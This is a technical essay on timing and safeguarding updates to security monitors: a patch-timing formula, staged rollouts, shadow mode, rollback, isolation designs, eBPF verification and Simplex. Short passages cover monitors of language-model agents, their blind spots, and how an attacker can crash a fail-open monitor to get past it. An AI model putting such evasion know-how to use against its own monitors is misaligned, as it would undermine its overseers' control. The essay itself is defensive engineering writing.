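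To estimate the risk of a faulty patch, the researchers looked up 136 CVE entries from 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20, about 18%. Half of those 20 faults were found within 17.5 days, but the mean was 64.2 days because a few took far longer, in one case 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty.

The curve on a graph of these delays bends at 10 days and again at 30. Beattie and colleagues suggest patching on one of those days if you can't estimate your own risk of a break-in. Adam Shostack, one of the team, summarized the findings in *Microsoft and Security* by saying that vendors replace about one patch in six, mostly within a month or so.

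Both days are based on only 20 faults, and the team admits that the bends could be due to chance in such a small sample. They also counted one Microsoft patch as faulty for six months, although it did no harm until Microsoft released a conflicting service pack four months in. Testing before then could not have found the fault.

This advice is now outdated. Attackers were trying to exploit the Drupal flaw two days after the patch came out, so a site that waited ten days would have been open to them for eight. Waiting also works only if other administrators install the patch sooner and report its faults, as Beattie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

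### The best day to deploy

The first section's model gives a formula for the best day to release an update to everyone once each risk is written as a function of time. Let *p* be the chance that a finished update is faulty, and suppose that testing finds faults at a constant rate, taking *τ* days on average. The chance that the update still has an undetected fault after *t* days is then *p* × exp(−*t*/*τ*), where exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. About 37% of faults remain undetected after *τ* days, and about 14% after 2*τ* days.

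Until the update is in place, attacks succeed at a rate of *λ* a day. The chance that at least one has succeeded by day *t* is 1 − exp(−*λt*). *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024) uses the same expression for the risk of postponing an update. If a fault costs *F* and a successful attack costs *A*, the expected cost of deploying on day *t* is

*F* × *p* × exp(−*t*/*τ*) + *A* × (1 − exp(−*λt*))

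The best day comes when the first part falls exactly as fast as the second rises:

(*F* × *p*/*τ*) × exp(−*t*/*τ*) = *A* × *λ* × exp(−*λt*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = ln(*F* × *p* / (*A* × *λ* × *τ*)) / (1/*τ* − *λ*)

The formula holds when *λτ* is below 1 and *F* × *p* is greater than *A* × *λ* × *τ*. If *λτ* is below 1 but *F* × *p* is no greater than *A* × *λ* × *τ*, even the first day of testing does more harm than good, and the update should go out at once. If *λτ* is above 1, attackers typically get in before testing finds anything, so waiting and then deploying is never the best choice. The operator should deploy at once if *F* × *p* is less than *A*, and otherwise not deploy this update at all.

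Three invented examples show how the formula behaves. In each of them, one update in 20 is faulty (*p* = 0.05).

| Update | *F* | *τ* | *λ* | Best day | Chance of a successful attack first | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm-only detector | *A* | 5 days | 0.001 | 11.6 | 1% | 0.016*A* |
| Blocking detector | 100*A* | 5 days | 0.02 | 21.7 | 35% | 0.42*A* |
| Blocking detector, faster tests | 100*A* | 0.5 days | 0.02 | 3.1 | 6% | 0.07*A* |

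For the alarm-only detector, *F* × *p* is 0.05*A* and *A* × *λ* × *τ* is 0.005*A*, so their ratio is 10. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30, by 0.199 gives a test of 11.6 days. The blocking detector faces twenty times as many attacks, but its update still needs a longer test because a fault in it does a hundred times as much harm. Its operator accepts a one-in-three chance of a successful attack during the test because releasing the update on any other day would be worse overall.

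Faster tests help far more than a deadline does. If the operator of the blocking detector had to meet CISA's strictest limit of three days, the loss from deploying on day three with the slower tests would be 2.8*A*, nearly seven times the minimum, because more than half of the faults would remain. With the faster tests, day three is almost exactly the best day to deploy anyway.

Faster tests also reduce the harm from a bad estimate of *F*, which nobody knows well. An estimate ten times too high moves the best day by almost 13 days when *τ* is 5 days, but by just over one day when *τ* is half a day.

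The same arithmetic shows a flaw in the 2002 rule. Total risk is lowest when one risk falls as fast as the other rises, but Beattie and colleagues patch when the two risks are equal and describe that as the point of lowest total risk. For the blocking detector, the two risks are equal on day 14.8, and deploying then would carry 23% more total risk than waiting until day 21.7.

Their data still give a rough idea of how much the attack rate matters. A fault rate of 18% and a median of 17.5 days correspond to a *τ* of about 25 days. With *F* equal to *A* and an attack rate of 0.001 a day, the best day to patch would be about day 51. At 0.02 a day, the formula's conditions are not met, and the operator should patch immediately.

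### Where the model fails

Most faults turn up early in testing, but a minority take months. In the 2002 data, the mean was 64.2 days and the median was 17.5. If testing found faults at a constant rate, a mean of 64.2 would imply a median of about 44. An operator who sets *τ* from the mean will therefore tend to wait too long, since most of the faults that testing can find will already have appeared by then.

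Some faults never turn up in testing. If 1% of updates have such a fault, they add 0.01*F* to the expected loss whichever day the update is released. The only way to reduce that amount is to lower *F* by limiting the damage a faulty update can do.

The model also assumes that engineers repair a fault as soon as they find it. In 16 of the 20 cases in the 2002 data, vendors published a replacement on the day they announced the problem, but some may have delayed the announcement until the replacement was ready. In a car, the team may have to restart re-verification after a repair.

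The attack rate is not constant either, and it may be high from the start. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 59 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation came before the first recorded patch, by a median of 7.6 days. That evidence was mostly a listing in a catalogue of exploited flaws, so the true gap could be longer or shorter. Attacks on such a flaw are already under way when testing of the update begins. An operator can do nothing about attacks that have already succeeded, but should set *λ* to the current attack rate, which may be much higher than usual.

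Later models relax some of these assumptions. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams use methods from utility theory and macroeconomics to derive separate patch timings for client machines and for the network, treating each arriving patch as a shock to both confidentiality and availability. *VulnGym* (2026) simulates defenders facing persistent attackers. The defender scans for flaws, ranks them and patches them in order, and each patch takes longer when more machines need it. The simple formula instead treats deployment as instant, which is roughly true for a hosted guardrail but quite wrong for a fleet of cars.

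*When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) treats the problem as a game, since attackers may change their behaviour when defenders change their patching rule. It also divides the cost of a patch into labour, downtime, size, dependencies and reboots. Most of these costs apply even to a perfect patch, but the formula omits them. A cost that is the same every day wouldn't change the best day to patch, but the cost of downtime often varies by day. A factory, for instance, may lose nothing by patching during a planned shutdown.

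### Releasing in stages

The formula assumes that everyone gets the update on the same day. In a staged rollout, a small group gets it first, and everyone else gets it later if nothing goes wrong.

CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its detection rules after the failure of July 2024. It first tries a new rule on a small number of machines, which is called canary testing, and then releases it to a series of larger groups, called deployment rings. After each step, the company waits for a period called bake-in time and collects data on crashes, slowdowns and sudden rises in false positives. If the data look bad, CrowdStrike withdraws the rule.

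This would very probably have caught the July fault. Millions of machines crashed in the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the rules, so a first ring of a few thousand would have shown the problem in less time than that. An hour's delay adds little risk in comparison, because even at the blocking detector's attack rate, the chance of a successful attack in any one hour is less than one in a thousand.

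Staging can also shorten *τ*, because real machines are used in situations that no laboratory has set up. Suppose the maker of the blocking detector immediately releases an update to 1% of machines, and experience on those machines cuts *τ* from 5 days to half a day. If harm is proportional to the number of machines, the first ring adds an expected harm of 1% × 100*A* × 0.05, or 0.05*A*. The other machines can get the update on day 3.1, which adds about 0.07*A*. The total of 0.12*A* is less than a third of the 0.42*A* expected from testing in the laboratory until day 21.7.

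Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes how the company releases updates to its monitor, Defender for Endpoint, at two speeds. New versions of the program and its kernel drivers come out monthly, after weeks of testing. They go first to Microsoft's own staff, on millions of devices, and then to customers in stages. Detection updates are also released in stages, but they can come several times a day, so they cannot spend weeks in each stage. To compensate, Microsoft never includes kernel changes in them, so a faulty one is unlikely to crash Windows. The company mainly relies on a small *F* for these updates because there is too little time to reduce *p*.

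Staging works less well when one release carries many unrelated changes. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, counted 1,093 fixes for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Windows update of November 2026. The same update finished repairing a fault from September's update that had stopped some USB headsets and other audio devices from working. Anyone who had put off updating to keep a headset working also missed the security fixes released in between, which the site puts at roughly a thousand a month. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports that Microsoft now updates its monitor, Defender's detection-and-response component, separately from the monthly Windows release, starting with Windows 10 devices in late May.

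### Microsoft's rules for security vendors

Microsoft now requires antivirus makers in its Microsoft Virus Initiative to stage their updates too, under version 3.0 of the programme. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release updates to their security products gradually, use deployment rings, and monitor the results. They must also test their incident response procedures. The wording doesn't distinguish between program code and detection rules, so it presumably covers both.

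The rules took effect on 1 April 2025, and Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) requires vendors to comply in order to keep the right to sign antivirus drivers for Windows. This is a strong sanction because a vendor that lost the right would struggle to ship a new driver. CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer said in June 2025 that his company had met all the new standards. David Weston, who runs operating-system security at Microsoft, told CRN that dozens of vendors had complied and that some others were taking longer. He called safe deployment "the most important thing you can do", whether or not a product runs in the kernel.

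Microsoft's membership page asks for a non-disclosure agreement and a yearly pass in an independent test of the product, but gives no minimum size for a ring and no minimum time between rings. A vendor could presumably comply with rings that last ten minutes. A single fixed period would suit few updates, because the best day in the examples above ranges from the 4th to the 22nd. But without any published figures, customers can't tell whether a vendor's rings last long enough to reveal problems. Some vendors describe their own procedures in public, as WatchGuard does in *Microsoft AMDR*, which it wrote to demonstrate compliance.

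### Shadow mode

Engineers can also run a new version on real inputs before letting it make decisions. In shadow mode, the old version of the monitor keeps making the decisions, while the new one receives the same inputs and only records what it would have done. Engineers then study the cases where the two disagree.

A fleet of cars can collect this kind of evidence quickly. Ten thousand cars in shadow mode would take three minutes or less to record the 250 to 500 hours of driving needed to test for one false positive in a billion messages. But those minutes might all come from the same dry afternoon, so the manufacturer would want to keep recording until the data included snow, tunnels and emergency braking.

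Shadow mode is better at finding false positives than missed attacks. Most real traffic is harmless, so a few days of it may contain no attack of the kind the update is meant to stop. Engineers have to supply the attacks themselves, usually from recordings.

The new version also uses processor time and memory even though it can't block anything. Cloudflare's 2019 rule was running this way when it overloaded the company's servers. Shadow testing also adds code that can fail, as Cloudflare found in December 2025 when its engineers switched off their tool for testing new rules.

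A blocking monitor in shadow mode never blocks, so the trial, like a replay of recorded traffic, can't show how the controlled system would respond to a block. Finding that out requires a test on real hardware or a release to the first ring of a staged rollout.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one malfunctions. It lowers *F*, since a fault that lasts ten minutes usually does less harm than one that lasts a day. It can't undo harm already done, such as a payment an agent made because the new guardrail failed to block it.

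During Cloudflare's 25-minute outage in December 2025, engineers spent 21 minutes working out what was wrong and deciding to reverse the change that caused it. The reversal then took about a minute to reach every server. Software that automatically reverses a change when error rates jump would save most of those 21 minutes. The repairs Cloudflare promised afterwards included automatic health checks and quick rollback for the data it uses to respond to threats.

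Rollback works only if a machine can still receive instructions, and the computers that crashed in July 2024 could not. Microsoft has since added quick machine recovery to Windows 11. When a widespread fault stops computers from starting normally, they start a small recovery system instead, through which Microsoft can send a repair. The feature is on by default in the Home edition, while companies decide whether to enable it. The new platform described in Microsoft's *What's next* became generally available on 17 November 2026. It also includes mechanisms to restore Windows if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027.

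Rolling back an update also restores the weakness it fixed, when more attackers are likely to know about it. This may be one reason Microsoft advises caution before rolling back an update on a large group of devices. If the update was meant to stop an attack already under way, an operator may do better to keep it and switch off only the faulty rule.

### How much does trouble-free running prove?

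The first ring has to be large enough to show the fault. Suppose an update crashes one machine in 1,000. A ring of 3,000 randomly chosen machines then has about a 95% chance of showing at least one crash, because the chance that none of them crashes is 0.999 to the power 3,000, or about 5%.

The vendor also has to notice the fault. If 1% of machines crash in a normal week for other reasons, a ring of 3,000 will have about 30 crashes, and that number varies by five or six from week to week. An update that causes one extra crash per 1,000 machines would add only three, which would not stand out. To detect it with similar confidence, the vendor would need a ring of more than 100,000, over thirty times larger, unless the crash reports identify the monitor as the cause.

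The calculation assumes that the ring resembles everyone else. Weston warns that vendors may draw false conclusions unless they choose rings with the right mix of places and hardware. If a fault affects only one model of brake unit, testing 3,000 cars without that unit won't reveal it. Microsoft uses its own staff as a first ring, which has the same weakness, since a software company's computers probably differ from a hospital's.

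Limits on dangerous failures can be so low that testing against them takes a very long time. At its strictest level, IEC 61508 requires a continuously running function to have fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with 95% confidence from operation alone takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles would need 125 days to accumulate those hours if every vehicle ran non-stop, or more than eight years if each ran for an hour a day.

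The count also restarts with every new version, unless somebody can show that the change doesn't affect the function being tested. A manufacturer that updates its detector every month will never reach 125 days on one version. If 100,000 cars each drive an hour a day for three days without trouble, that only supports a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is a thousand times the acceptable limit. Staged rollout is good at finding faults that quickly affect many machines, but it can't replace analysis and proof for a braking fault that occurs once in a hundred million hours.

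Testing an update on more machines doesn't reveal a fault whose trigger hasn't yet occurred anywhere. CrowdStrike's fault of July 2024 was like this, and so is the missed braking deadline in the ten-line detector patch. A hundred thousand cars could run that patch without trouble until somebody attacked one. Engineers have to create such conditions on purpose. If a fault appears only in freezing weather and they are testing in July, they need a cold chamber or have to wait until winter.

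### The first group, and the attackers in it

A staged rollout reveals a fault when it affects some of the users who have the update. If a group of 3,000 machines gets the update, a fault that affects one in 1,000 will affect three of them on average. This is acceptable if the fault makes three office computers restart, but not if it makes the brakes fail in three cars.

Microsoft advises customers to put lower-value machines in the earlier rings and higher-value ones in the later rings. A car maker cannot sort its drivers this way, because no driver's safety matters less than another's. It can start with its own test vehicles and trained drivers, who know they are taking part in a test, although nearby pedestrians have not agreed to it. If a monitor can interfere with braking, the first public ring should come after the full re-verification, as a last check on it.

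Customers who can choose when to receive an update may all choose to go last. CrowdStrike lets its customers decide where and when they receive new rules, which is reasonable after the 2024 outage. But if most of them pick the last ring, the early rings become too small to reveal many faults, and any fault they miss reaches nearly everyone at once. The 2002 footnote about everybody waiting applies here too. A vendor can avoid this problem by using its own machines as the first ring and rewarding customers who go early.

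Attackers can also buy the product, and may be in the first group to receive an update. While other customers wait, the attackers can work back from the update to an exploit, as Miggo's researchers did with Drupal's patch. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends that organisations set a target for how long a critical patch takes to reach every affected machine, and separate the safeguards they need from those that survive through "bureaucratic inertia".

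Defenders may not know that a patch has been released. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured the time between the release of a patched version of a software package and GitHub's review of the matching security advisory. The median was 2 days for advisories that began on GitHub and 28 days for those imported from the US government's vulnerability database. Many users get no alert until the review, while an attacker who watches the code already has the patch.

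In the model, the first release makes *λ* jump for everyone who is still waiting. The alarm-only detector was worth testing for 11.6 days at an attack rate of 0.001 a day. If the first public ring raises the rate to 0.02 while *τ* stays at 5 days, *A* × *λ* × *τ* becomes 0.1*A*, which is more than the 0.05*A* at stake from a fault. Each further day of waiting then adds more expected harm than it prevents. Slow tests therefore belong before the first release, while the update is still secret, and the public stages should be short, perhaps hours for a detection rule.

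A hosted guardrail reveals less to attackers because its rules stay on the provider's servers, and attackers can only send requests and read the answers. But an attacker with accounts in several rings can notice that a trick has stopped working in one and then use it as much as possible in the others before they get the update.

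## Can the monitor be separated from the system it watches?

A staged rollout limits how many systems a faulty update reaches. Engineers can also separate the monitor from safety-critical functions, so that a faulty update affects less of each system. If a new detector cannot disturb the braking software, the team does not have to retest the brakes whenever the detector changes.

Braband and Schäbe (2021), in *Safety vs. Security*, propose designing whole systems around this separation. They would leave certified safety software, which they call "golden code", unchanged and put frequently changing security functions in a separate part. They work for Siemens's rail business and the testing company TÜV Rheinland and write mainly about railways.

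### Golden code in practice

The simplest of their designs puts a security component in front of the safety system, for example a filter that passes only permitted messages. Engineers can patch the filter without changing the safety system, but a bad patch can still delay messages or make the connection less reliable. Somebody also has to check that the filter is working, because a filter that has stopped blocking anything looks the same as one with nothing to block. Encryption has a built-in check: if the component at one end fails to encrypt or decrypt, the other end detects that messages are missing. This check fails if both ends have the same fault, for example if somebody has switched off encryption on both.

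A more ambitious design runs the same safety program on two computers. Engineers seal one and change it only when the safety program itself needs a new version. The other also runs a virus checker, which they can patch as often as they like after some integration tests. A device called a voter compares the two outputs, and the system acts, for instance by moving a railway switch, only if they match. An attacker who takes over the patchable computer cannot move the switch, because the sealed computer's output will not match. But a patch that crashes the patchable computer leaves the switch stuck, because the sealed computer cannot move it alone.

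Braband and Schäbe suggest extending the design to two frozen and two patchable computers with a majority vote. A majority of four is three, so every decision needs at least one computer of each kind. Operators could patch one computer while the other three keep working. If the patch crashes it, the railway keeps running and the operators know not to install the patch on the second patchable computer.

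Some systems cannot keep all their security functions outside the safety program. Trains and trackside equipment, for example, may encrypt their messages inside it, and that encryption becomes outdated. For such systems, the paper recommends adding a patchable layer outside the golden code to compensate for weaknesses in the fixed encryption. It also advises choosing fixed encryption with enough spare strength that nobody can break it "within the next months". That period seems short for code that is supposed to stay unchanged for years, although the outer layer could take over once the fixed encryption becomes too weak. Where strict separation is possible, the paper instead recommends an "onion skin" design, in which the security functions completely surround the safety functions.

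The argument for all these designs holds only if the patchable part cannot disturb the frozen part. Braband and Schäbe leave it to the engineer to ensure this. Their diagram of the two computers omits the inputs, the power supply, the communication and the separation between the channels, and they acknowledge "still some homework to do".

These omissions matter a good deal. If both computers read the same sensor, an attacker who forges its readings gets the same wrong answer from both, and the voter approves it. If a bad patch floods a shared network, the frozen computer may get no readings at all. And if the safety program has a security flaw, both computers have it, and fixing it requires changing the golden code.

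### How to keep the two parts apart

ISO 26262 calls the condition freedom from interference, which means that a fault in one part cannot spread to another and cause a breach of a safety requirement. A fault can spread through shared memory, through timing, or through the information the parts exchange.

Separate hardware prevents most of this. If the ten-line detector patch from the earlier example ran on its own control unit, it could not overwrite the braking software's memory or use up its processor time, but it could still send harmful messages over the shared CAN wires.

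Partitioning is cheaper because the two programs share a processor. Memory-protection hardware stops each program from writing outside its own area, so if the detector wrote past the end of its table, it would crash without corrupting the braking data. A scheduler also gives each program fixed slots of processor time.

Suppose the detector from the earlier example has a fixed slot of 0.4 milliseconds in every 10-millisecond cycle. It used at most 0.3 milliseconds (3% of the processor) before the patch and 0.5 milliseconds (5%) after it. With the fixed slot, the braking software never loses any time. But in a flood of 40 messages per cycle, the patched detector needs 12.5 microseconds for each message and gets through only 32 of them, so it misses one message in five during the attack it was written for. The partition has turned a safety fault into a security fault, which is an improvement,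 but the team still has to check the detector's timing.

Partitions also isolate software less completely on processors with several cores, because the cores often share a cache and a path to main memory. A detector that reads a lot of memory on one core can slow the braking software on another, even if both keep to their slots. Unless the hardware limits each core's memory traffic, engineers have to measure this slowdown again when an update changes how the detector uses memory.

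A monitor that only observes can use a one-way tap, which copies network traffic to the monitor and gives it no way to send anything back. On an optical link, the tap can be a fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. On a CAN bus, the designer can leave the detector's transmit line unconnected, so that even a bad software update cannot make the detector send or corrupt a message on the bus. The detector then needs another route for its alarms, and it cannot block messages.

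### Moving monitors out of the Windows kernel

On an office computer, the most important boundary is between the kernel and user mode, where ordinary applications run. CrowdStrike's 2024 update crashed Windows because the faulty program ran in the kernel. Microsoft's new security platform for Windows 11 lets security products do more of their work in user mode. Windows detects events and reports them to the product, which can send Windows a request to block anything it classifies as dangerous. If the product reads an invalid memory address in user mode, its own process should crash, but Windows should keep running.

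The first release covers events in the file system, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of files, programs and other resources in use. Eight vendors have announced products:

| Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
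| ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) shows that the move is only partial. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* describes the early platform as an optional alternative to the kernel. CrowdStrike's technology chief now says the platform will "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection, which suggests that Falcon will keep its driver. A fault in that driver could still crash the machine.

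Sophos's Windows product suggests what may stay in the kernel. Before the move, it had five kernel drivers. Two intercepted file and program activity, which the new platform covers. Two intercepted network activity, which Microsoft does not list among the areas for the first release. The fifth loads early in startup, and Windows required such a driver from any product that registers as an antivirus.

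Even a security product that moved entirely into user mode could do harm. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that a security process in user mode can still hang, slow down other work or apply the wrong rules. In November 2025, Cloudflare's bot detector gave every request a score of zero, and a user-mode monitor could similarly reject every file.

### Checking a monitor before the kernel runs it

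Linux can instead keep the monitor in the kernel and check its code before it runs. Its eBPF facility lets users load small programs into the running kernel without changing the kernel's own code. *BeePL* (2025) lists packet filtering, system call tracing and malware inspection among eBPF's uses.

A developer compiles the program into bytecode, a compact set of instructions, and asks the kernel to load it. Before the program can run, a part of the kernel called the verifier must prove that it is safe. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the verifier follows every path the program could take, one instruction at a time, and tracks what is known about each value. If a program reads the 20th byte of a network packet, for example, it must first check that the packet is at least 20 bytes long. The verifier allows the read on the path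 where the check succeeded and rejects a program that has no such check. It also rejects programs that might never finish.

This would help with detection updates. An eBPF monitor can keep its rules in a data table outside the program, and the verifier's proof has to hold for any values in that table. So a new rule could not make an approved program read past the end of a list, as CrowdStrike's rule did in 2024, unless the verifier was wrong.

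The verifier can only approximate what a program does, so it rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects had made to safe programs to get them past the verifier. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a large program into smaller ones, and the developers of one caching system had to split theirs into seven. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* gives an example of correct code, a few lines long, that the verifier rejects when the developer compiles it without optimisation. An engineer patching a monitor during an attack might therefore have to spend time rewriting a program that was already safe.

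The verifier also accepts some incorrect programs. *Heimdall* (2026) presents a tool that uses a language model to translate existing eBPF programs into the programming language Rust. The researchers confirmed nine classes of bug that the verifier lets through, and the tool found nine bugs in existing programs, eight of which the developers have acknowledged and fixed. In one class, the program has the kernel copy data into a buffer and then uses the buffer without checking whether the copy succeeded. The verifier checks that the kernel may write to the buffer, but not that the program checks the result. The tool found and fixed 137 such unchecked results in 115 programs. A security monitor with this bug could compare an empty file name with a list of malicious ones and let the file through, missing the attack without crashing the kernel.

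The checking software can also have faults. *Keel* (2026) studied BCF, an extension that lets the kernel accept a mathematical proof that a program is safe, and found 13 previously unknown bugs in the code that checks these proofs. Some made the kernel read or write outside the proper memory, and an attacker could use some to forge a proof for an unsafe program. The researchers wrote a replacement and formally verified it. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026) notes that an approved program can still go wrong, because the kernel translates the bytecode into machine code after the verifier has approved it, and a mistake in the translation can invalidate the proof. None of this work reports a monitor that crashed in use, so it shows how eBPF can fail but not how often.

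### When the monitor has to block

All these barriers are easiest to defend when the monitor only observes. A blocking monitor needs a way to act on the controlled system, and its wrong decisions can affect that system just as its right ones do. A CAN detector with its own processor, memory and power supply can still destroy healthy brake messages. The effect on the brake unit is the same whether the detector crashed, learned from bad data or correctly applied a bad rule.

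The two-computer railway design has the same weakness. If an update makes the virus checker delete the safety program as a suspected virus, the two computers no longer agree and the switch stops moving. The frozen computer cannot prevent this, because it only stops the update from causing a wrong movement.

Engineers can reduce this harm by putting a small fixed program between the monitor and the controlled system to limit what the monitor can do. In the CAN example, thirty-two failed transmissions in a row can silence a brake unit. The program might let the detector destroy at most three messages carrying the brake unit's identifier each second. Each successful transmission takes 1 off the unit's error counter, so if the unit sends 100 messages a second, the counter can't build up. A false alarm would then delay a braking message by about a millisecond instead of silencing the unit.

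The limiter weakens the defence, though. If an attacker flooded the network with messages carrying the brake unit's identifier, only three a second would be blocked and the rest would get through. The limiter's designer has to decide in advance how much harm from false alarms to accept in order to stop such an attack, and a later detection update can't change that decision.

### The Simplex arrangement

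Unlike a fixed limit on the number of blocked messages, the Simplex architecture takes account of what the machine is doing. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software without endangering the machine it runs. Normally, a complex controller that may be new or poorly understood runs the machine, while a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A switch, also verified, transfers control to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state in which that controller could no longer keep it safe.

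Take a car travelling at 30 metres a second towards a stationary lorry. The complex controller is a learned driving system, and the simple one can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. Stopping takes

*v*² / (2*b*) = 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres

where *v* is the speed and *b* the braking rate. The switch checks the distance ten times a second. Between two checks, the driving system might do the worst possible thing and accelerate, say at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 3 metres and reach 30.3 metres a second, from which it needs another 76.5 metres to stop. The switch therefore has to hand over by the time the lorry is 79.5 metres away. At greater distances, the driving system can do whatever it likes, even if nobody has ever tested it.

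The guarantee depends on correct assumptions about the physics. On a wet road that halves the braking rate, the car would need 156 metres to stop, and a switch set for dry roads would act far too late. The switch also needs the lorry's position from a sensor that neither the driving system nor an attacker can falsify. This is difficult in automated driving because recognising an obstacle often requires machine learning. The simple controller and the switch also need their own guaranteed memory and processor time, so Simplex depends on the isolation described above. Finally, Simplex needs a simple action that is safe, but a car that brakes to a halt on a motorway may be hit from behind.

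Where these conditions hold, engineers can treat a learned intrusion detector as another complex part. The detector can send a command to cut off a suspicious radar or isolate a control unit, but the switch carries it out only if the simple controller could still stop the car afterwards. A bad update might then stop the car unnecessarily, but it couldn't disable the brakes. The team could retrain the detector without re-verifying the simple controller or the switch, as long as the assumptions behind both still held.

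A Simplex system needs a check on the main computer's decisions as well as a backup computer. *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns* (Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner, 2013) describes a device that protects an electrical substation from excessive voltage. Its two processors use separate sensor data and run differently written software that does the same job. A chip checks the results of each processor's self-tests and switches to the backup if the main processor fails them. This protects the substation from a broken processor, but a processor with a bad update could pass its self-tests and still make wrong decisions. Simplex would check whether each decision would leave the network in a state that the backup can handle.

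Simplex is harder to apply to a language-model agent, because there is no formula, like the one for stopping distance, for calculating when the agent must be stopped. The nearest equivalent is probably a small fixed program that allows only actions it can undo. For example, it might copy a file before letting the agent delete the original. It would have to hold emails and payments for a person to approve, because it could not undo them once they were sent.

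### Should a failed monitor stop the system?

Even a well-separated monitor will sometimes crash, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it fails open or closed. In Preschern and colleagues' classification of attacks, an attack that only shuts down a system does not threaten safety if the system is safe when off. If it isn't, cutting off its inputs or outputs can be as dangerous as tampering with them. The same is true when a failed monitor cuts them off.

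| Controlled system | If the monitor fails open | If the monitor fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle | It keeps driving, and an attack may go undetected | It may lose messages needed for braking or steering |
| Power plant | It keeps generating while open to attack | It may shut down, or its operators may lose control from outside |
| Language-model agent | It may pay, delete or send things unchecked | Its users lose the service, and some tasks stop halfway |

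For a moving vehicle, failing open is usually safer. The car can cut its outside connections, which it doesn't need for braking, and display a warning to stop when possible. Preventing a parked car from starting can be reasonable, so the right choice may change within a single journey.

In a power plant, whether a monitor should fail open or closed depends on where it is. If it guards the link to the office network, it can fail closed, because the operators can usually run the plant from its own control room for a while. A monitor in the path of safety equipment should normally fail open. The substation device, for example, has to cut off part of the power network when the voltage gets too high, and it could not detect this if a failed monitor blocked its sensor readings. Shutting down is not always enough, because a nuclear reactor still needs cooling afterwards.

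An agent is easier to stop than a car, so a monitor that guards irreversible actions can fail closed, blocking those actions when it isn't working. The agent could keep reading documents and drafting replies while payments and deletions wait. But stopping an agent can also do harm. If it is stopped while moving customer records between databases, it might have deleted the old copies before writing all the new ones. Its designer needs to mark where it can safely stop, or make sure that somebody can undo an unfinished task.

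Attackers can exploit either choice. If they know that a monitor fails open, they can crash it and then attack the unguarded system. If it fails closed, they can stop the system just by crashing the monitor. The monitor's record of accidental failures is little help in estimating this risk, because an attacker chooses when the failure happens. A vehicle maker whose monitor fails open should therefore treat a sudden crash of the monitor as a possible sign of attack.

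### Costs in hardware, visibility and speed

The railway design with two computers needs twice the hardware of a single one, plus a voter, and the four-computer version doubles it again. Partitions avoid most of the extra hardware but waste processor time. To check every message in the flood, the detector needs a 0.5-millisecond slot in every cycle, and much of that slot would be idle in normal traffic.

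A separate monitor also sees less. A detector on the CAN wires cannot read the brake unit's memory, and a network tap cannot read encrypted traffic without the keys. Monitors of AI agents have the same problem. CrowdStrike (2026) argues that a monitor on the network cannot see an agent that uses a model running on the same computer, while controls built into the agent see the prompt but miss the model's response and some of the agent's actions. The company sells a product that combines these positions, so it has an interest in finding each one inadequate, but the argument is plausible. It also offers a version of its sensor that runs inside the virtual machine (a simulated computer) of Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork. This sensor sees more but is less separate, since a faulty update to it could disrupt the machine the agent works in.

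Separating the monitor from the system it watches makes blocking slower. One of Sophos's drivers suspends an activity while a service in user mode decides whether to allow it. If each decision took 50 microseconds, a job that opened 100,000 files one after another would take five seconds longer. Most office users would hardly notice, but a CAN detector has much less time. At 500,000 bits a second, a common speed for CAN, a message with eight data bytes lasts about a quarter of a millisecond. To block a message, the detector has to corrupt it before it ends, so it cannot wait for an answer from a computer elsewhere in the car.

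## Can an update be confined so that less has to be re-verified?

A detector with its own processor is easy to update without retesting the brakes. But many cars run both on one control unit, and no manufacturer will fit a second processor to a car it has already sold. Engineers can instead limit which parts of the system each patch can affect, so that they only have to re-verify those parts. They can also organise the evidence from earlier verification so that a small change invalidates only some of it.

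Much of the research on confining patches grew out of hotpatching, which means changing a program while it runs. Hotpatching avoids a restart but doesn't necessarily reduce testing. *Analysis of Existing Dynamic Software Updating Techniques* (Mugarza, Parra and Jacob, 2018) uses a nuclear reactor to show why a restart can be unacceptable. Just after shutdown, the fuel still gives off about 6.5% of the reactor's earlier power as heat, so the software that controls the cooling cannot stop for an update. Mugarza, Parra and Jacob reviewed twenty hotpatching systems, and none complied with safety standards.

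### A patch for one task

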